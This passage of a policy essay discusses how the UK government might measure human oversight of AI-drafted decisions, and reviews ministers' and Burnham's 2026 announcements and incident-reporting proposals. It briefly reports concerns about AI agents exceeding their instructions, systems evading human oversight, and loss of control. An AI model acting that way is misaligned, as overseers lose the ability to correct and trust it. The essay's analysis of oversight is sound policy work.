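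The best practical argument for a new body is that a government doesn't need AI companies' permission to measure its own offices. It can count how many AI-drafted decisions its officials check, plant test errors in those drafts, and time how long staff take to undo a mistake. This would cover the part of the problem that ministers have the most direct authority over, though it wouldn't reveal what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

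### Reasons it could fail

Data on AI research are private, and the companies that hold them have commercial and security reasons to keep them that way. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. This would work only if companies believed the government would exclude those that refused.

They might not believe it, because Britain depends heavily on foreign technology. The UK Government reports that two companies controlled between 70% and 90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. It also considers a future in which dominant technology companies threaten to leave unless governments lower taxes and loosen rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds it unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain will have access to the most advanced AI. The Green MP Sian Berry (2026) argued in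 April that the national register wrongly omits dependence on foreign technology companies. She points out that a supplier cutting off its service calls for different preparations than a cyber attack, though officials might reply that the register's cyber attack scenarios are similar enough.

The government's dependence on AI also gives ministers a reason not to examine how well it is overseen. A department that has used AI to reduce its staff will be reluctant to publish a figure showing that nobody now checks half of its decisions. A body that reported to the same ministers would have the same problem as the European Commission's foresight staff.

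A further objection is that governments already have many warnings. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke in October 2025 of future risks from autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight. In a January 2026 debate reported by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. Heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI in September. Responding for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) demanded immediate limits on AI systems improving themselves in *We must pressure AI companies*.

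This objection is persuasive against a body that would only publish more warnings. As in the eight cases that Boin and colleagues studied, experts can see the threat, but the response is missing. The objection is weaker against regular measurement, because existing warnings mostly concern what future systems might do, whereas a count of unchecked decisions would show what an institution had already stopped doing. But the count would have to come with a duty to respond. Otherwise the new body could end up reassuring ministers, as the pandemic flu board reassured Matt Hancock.

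### A test from late 2026

Britain's recent statements on AI are a test of whether warnings lead to duties. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Labour was in government and had not introduced it. In March 2026 Narayan wrote that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

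The Hugging Face attack in July provided some evidence. On 4 September the chair of the UK Parliament's science committee asked Narayan, by then the minister for AI, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The following week the government declined to support a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but left room for narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026).

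When Narayan announced his plans in October, he told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they can't control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would consider stronger legal protections and ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and the duty to report might fall on the organisations that AI systems harm instead of the companies that build them.

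Polo's criticism seems fair, and her point about who reports matters a good deal for a slow threat. A hospital that is attacked can report that its systems failed, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Only the developer can count the cases where its agents exceeded their instructions and it stopped them in time. Those near misses are the precursor events that would show whether oversight was weakening.

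Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July, went further on 30 November. He told Parliament's Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His main evidence was the letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

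Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked for international agreement on four principles: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

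These statements make more commitments than October's. Someone who can settle disputes between departments is now responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, and one piece of work has a deadline. But Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent, and the institute still tests their models by invitation. The G20 leaders won't meet in Britain until November 2027. At the four-month doubling rate, capabilities would grow eightfold while governments negotiated, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long.

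The only new legal duty close to being adopted is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro. That could produce useful figures on attacks, but the duty would again fall mainly on the organisations attacked. The figures also wouldn't show whether people in an AI company or a benefits office were checking less of AI's work.

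The timing makes it hard to credit the Cabinet committee entirely to the institute's letter. A cyber attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham suspected that the attackers had used AI. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. The institute had been briefing him too, so its warnings may well have mattered, but he was already acting when the letter arrived. The attack may have helped by making a known problem urgent, as the 2007 floods helped the flood budget. If so, the committee risks concentrating on preventing a similar attack, which is a different problem from losing oversight.

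The government could turn the first of Burnham's principles into a duty without waiting for the G20 or the AI companies. The Cabinet committee could choose three departments that use AI to draft decisions, and have an independent body plant errors in the drafts and publish the share that officials catch. The committee could also decide in advance that if the share falls below, for example, 70%, the responsible minister must pay for more reviewers or explain to a select committee why they won't. The independent body could measure the share at least twice before the summit in November 2027, enough to show whether oversight in those departments was getting better or worse.
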